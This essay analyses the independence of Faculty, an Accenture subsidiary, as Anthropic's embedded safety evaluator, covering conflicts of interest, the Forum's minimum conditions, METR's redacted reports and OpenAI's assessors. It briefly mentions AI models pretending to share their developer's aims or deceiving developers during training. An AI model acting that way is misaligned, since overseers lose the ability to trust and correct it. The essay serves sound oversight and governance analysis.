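In January 2025 the Guardian reported that Faculty, which had been testing AI models for AISI, was also developing AI for military drones. Jolly (2025), in *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech*, quoted a defence industry partner's claim that Faculty had "experience developing and deploying AI models on to UAVs" (unmanned aerial vehicles). The phrase could refer to surveillance drones or armed ones. Jolly added that Faculty focused on reselling other companies' models, notably OpenAI's, and advising clients how to use them.

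These facts support two separate objections. Somebody who thinks companies shouldn't help build autonomous weapons will object to the drone work even if Faculty's safety tests are flawless. This ethical objection has little bearing on whether the test results are accurate. The second objection is that defence work could bias a test in particular cases, for example if AISI asked Faculty to assess a model that one of Faculty's military clients wanted to use.

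The reselling is a more direct conflict of interest, because Faculty earns money when clients adopt OpenAI's models and so has a reason to hope they test well. But AISI was the client for the government tests, and OpenAI wasn't paying for them. AISI had its own technical staff, used other suppliers, and decided for itself what the results meant, so it would have had a fair chance of noticing if Faculty had gone easy on a model.

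Faculty's job at Anthropic lacks that protection, because the company under evaluation is also the client.

### The agreement of September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in an essay that month to bring in embedded evaluators, outside organisations that work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. On 18 September Anthropic named Accenture as the first, with Faculty leading the work. Anthropic said embedded evaluators could observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. They could also report incidents and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

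As an embedded evaluator, Faculty has to judge a company's conduct as well as its models, which is much more than it had to judge in its earlier work on Anthropic's biology tests.

Anthropic will fund the work directly, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture also each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of evaluation. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) described the companies as "committing" the money, which is stronger than Anthropic's word, "expect". Anthropic's share may also go to other evaluators, and Accenture plans to spend its share itself, so neither sum is a fee to Faculty. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading, so investors apparently expected the work, or a closer tie to Anthropic, to be profitable.

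Anthropic said that many details were still being worked out and that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. That left open some of the most important questions about independence, such as whether Faculty can publish a damaging finding and whether it would lose the work if it did.

### Accenture also sells Claude

Accenture had other business with Anthropic before the evaluation agreement. On 9 December 2025, a month before Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, Anthropic announced that it and Accenture were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group. About 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude, and tens of thousands of its developers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Stanciuc reported that Accenture now has the largest deployment of Claude Code. The two companies have also jointly launched a security product, Cyber.AI.

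Szkutak (2025) reported in *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership* that Accenture confirmed the deal was for three years but wouldn't discuss the money. The deal should therefore come up for renewal around the end of 2028, less than halfway through the five years of planned investment in evaluation, so Accenture may well be negotiating over Claude while Faculty is writing about its safety.

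Accenture uses Claude heavily, so it has good reason to want somebody to find the model's flaws. But it also sells help with deploying Claude, which gives it a reason not to want those flaws made public. It tells potential clients that its Claude experts can take them to full-scale deployment "with less risk", and a critical report from its own subsidiary would make that harder to sell. The conflict is therefore more likely to affect what Faculty publishes than what it tells Anthropic privately. That is still a serious problem, since Anthropic says one purpose of embedded evaluation is to inform the public.

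Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Claude deal, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). This weakens any motive to favour Anthropic over its main rival, but it also gives Accenture a reason to keep both frontier developers happy.

### Five conditions for an embedded evaluator

On the day of the Anthropic agreement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that test AI, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how such arrangements should work. More than 100 people have signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. The letter responds to calls from AI companies for embedded evaluators and doesn't mention Accenture or Faculty, so the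 verdicts below are not the signatories'.

| The Forum's condition | Faculty at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| 1. Meaningful independence | **Unmet** overall |
| – no AI company owns or governs the evaluator | Met |
| – no other significant commercial business with the AI company | Unmet |
| – full editorial control, and no payment that depends on the findings | Unknown |
| – conflicts of interest disclosed and mitigated | Business ties public; mitigation unknown |
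| 2. Several evaluators with different expertise and views | **Met** since October |
| 3. Openness about methods, findings, access and terms | **Unknown** |
| 4. Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | **Unknown** |
| 5. Access equal to that of highly privileged staff | **Unknown**, though Anthropic promised something close |

The clause on commercial business most weakens Faculty's claim to independence. Anthropic's agreement is with Accenture, and Warner is both Faculty's chief executive and Accenture's chief technology officer. This weakens any reply from Accenture that Faculty is the evaluator and other parts of Accenture sell Claude. Accenture could separate Faculty's evaluators from its Claude sales staff, as auditors and banks do with conflicting teams, but Warner would have responsibilities on both sides.

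It could also argue that the business isn't "significant". Nobody outside the companies knows how much money is involved, and Claude may account for only a small share of Accenture's revenue. Even so, a dedicated business group, 30,000 trained staff and the largest deployment of Claude Code are hard to call minor.

Anthropic could settle most of the unknowns by agreeing to better terms, such as giving Faculty the right to publish or guaranteeing its funding for several years. But no contract for the evaluation work can remove the conflict over Claude. To remove it, Accenture would have to give up either Faculty or a business it has spent a year building.

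Anthropic has done well on the second condition. In October it said it was also working with SecureBio and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It said it was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Forum also wants companies to let evaluators explain publicly where they disagree, and METR has already done so.

The third condition covers the terms of the evaluation as well as its results. The Forum wants evaluators to be able to speak to a company's board without a filter. It would let the company redact a report only temporarily, and only to protect specific interests such as security and customers' data.

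Accenture's size may help with the fourth. Accenture could lose the evaluation work without much trouble, whereas losing a large client could have hurt Faculty badly when it was a loss-making start-up. But Anthropic could still punish Accenture for a harsh report through the Claude partnership, which the Forum's proposed funding protections might not cover.

The fifth condition is harder to judge from an announcement, as OpenAI's version of the scheme shows. Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. When OpenAI announced its pilot in November, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. One of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any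 employee not on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other staff and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic may give more access, but its September promise to Faculty was about as vague as Altman's.

### How Anthropic defends the arrangement

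Stanciuc reported that Anthropic conceded in the announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and said it was paying directly because neither kind of funding existed yet. Several developers could pay into a pooled fund and someone else could choose the evaluators, so no single company could cut off a critic. That would be a clear improvement, but Accenture would still be selling Claude.

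The British government has already paid Faculty for safety research, but it would need a company's consent or a new law to place evaluators inside that company for years.

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic wrote that it looks for evaluators with expertise and independence. The expertise includes understanding how tests can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Anthropic defines independence partly as holding no equity in the company being evaluated and not depending on it financially or operationally.

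Anthropic's test is easier to pass than the Forum's. A firm as large as Accenture can do a great deal of business with Anthropic without depending on it, so Accenture could pass Anthropic's financial test and fail the Forum's. The Forum's rule is better here because an evaluator might soften a report to keep business it could survive losing. Accenture might also have some trouble with the operational part of Anthropic's test if tens of thousands of its developers come to rely on Claude Code.

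Anthropic's argument for choosing Accenture is that it helps businesses and governments use AI in many industries. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, quoted Anthropic as saying that the understanding Accenture gains from this work "informs their safety approach". This experience should help with some of the evaluation, because a tester who has seen how banks and hospitals connect a model to their systems will think of failures that a laboratory researcher might miss. The experience is less useful for judging whether an unreleased model is deceiving its developers during training. Accenture also gets it from deploying models, including Claude, for clients, which is the same business that creates the conflict of interest.

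### METR, and the conflicts of nonprofits

METR is a useful comparison because Anthropic has given it a similar role on different financial terms. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies have given it free access to their models, and it uses some of that access for its own research and engineering. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators had moved into Anthropic's offices and that the company couldn't veto their conclusions.

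Three weeks later METR published two assessments of how far AI is speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An outside evaluator that can make such a finding public is doing much of what the Forum had in mind.

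According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and describe the important ones.

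Redaction makes the evaluator's independence more important, because readers who can't see the evidence have to trust whoever did. If Faculty published an equally redacted report with a reassuring conclusion, a sceptical reader would have good reason to give it less weight than METR's.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes about AI evaluation, thinks METR and its peers deserve less trust too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that wealthy people who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies and their investors had the same links to an environmental watchdog. The argument also applies to the letter. The Forum's members include nonprofit evaluators, and a rule against commercial business excludes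 consultancies that compete with them for this work. Employees of METR and SecureBio signed the letter, and Anthropic named both organisations as evaluators the following month.

In a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman looks for gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's detailed standard. The standard covers whether evaluation staff also work for the company they are assessing, but not whether they recently left it or hope to join it. Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosure that one person on the Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The standard also does not address an evaluator's fear of losing future access because of a harsh report.

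These criticisms are fair, and they show that refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator independent. But they are about structure and appearances, and Bak-Coleman doesn't show that a conflict changed a particular finding. They also don't make Faculty look more independent than METR. Faculty has the same reason as METR to worry about losing access, and its staff could also be tempted by jobs at Anthropic. It also has to worry about losing Anthropic's fees and its parent company's Claude business. METR's donors are a separate concern, but a donor with a stake in an AI company has a less direct hold over an evaluator than a client that can end a contract.

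Bak-Coleman notes that two American heart associations let panel members with a relevant commercial tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Under a similar rule at Anthropic, Faculty could still design tests, run them and publish the results, which is the work it has the best record in. An evaluator that doesn't sell Claude would judge the overall risk.

### Progress so far, and OpenAI's choice of evaluators

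Accenture was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, but METR may have been the first to start. In the October update, Anthropic said it had begun giving METR's team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. It mentioned Accenture and SecureBio more briefly, as evaluators it was "also working with". This suggests that some work with Faculty was under way, but it does not show that Faculty's staff had the same access or right to publish.

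OpenAI has worked with Faculty since 2023 but didn't choose it for its own embedded assessment scheme. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's reasons could have had nothing to do with independence. Its first assessments are mostly about alignment and monitoring, in which these four specialise, whereas much of Faculty's known testing has been about misuse.

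The scheme includes at least one company with commercial ties. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought its role looked a lot like contract work. Bak-Coleman points out that Goodfire, which is now assessing OpenAI, also received investment from OpenAI's rival Anthropic in April 2025.

Some of OpenAI's assessors have disclosed their terms. Apollo is sending six people for four months and plans two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains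 what its staff will examine over six weeks, what they expect to publish and under what conditions they will work. A similar statement from Faculty could settle several of the unknowns in the table, even before Faculty had any findings to report.
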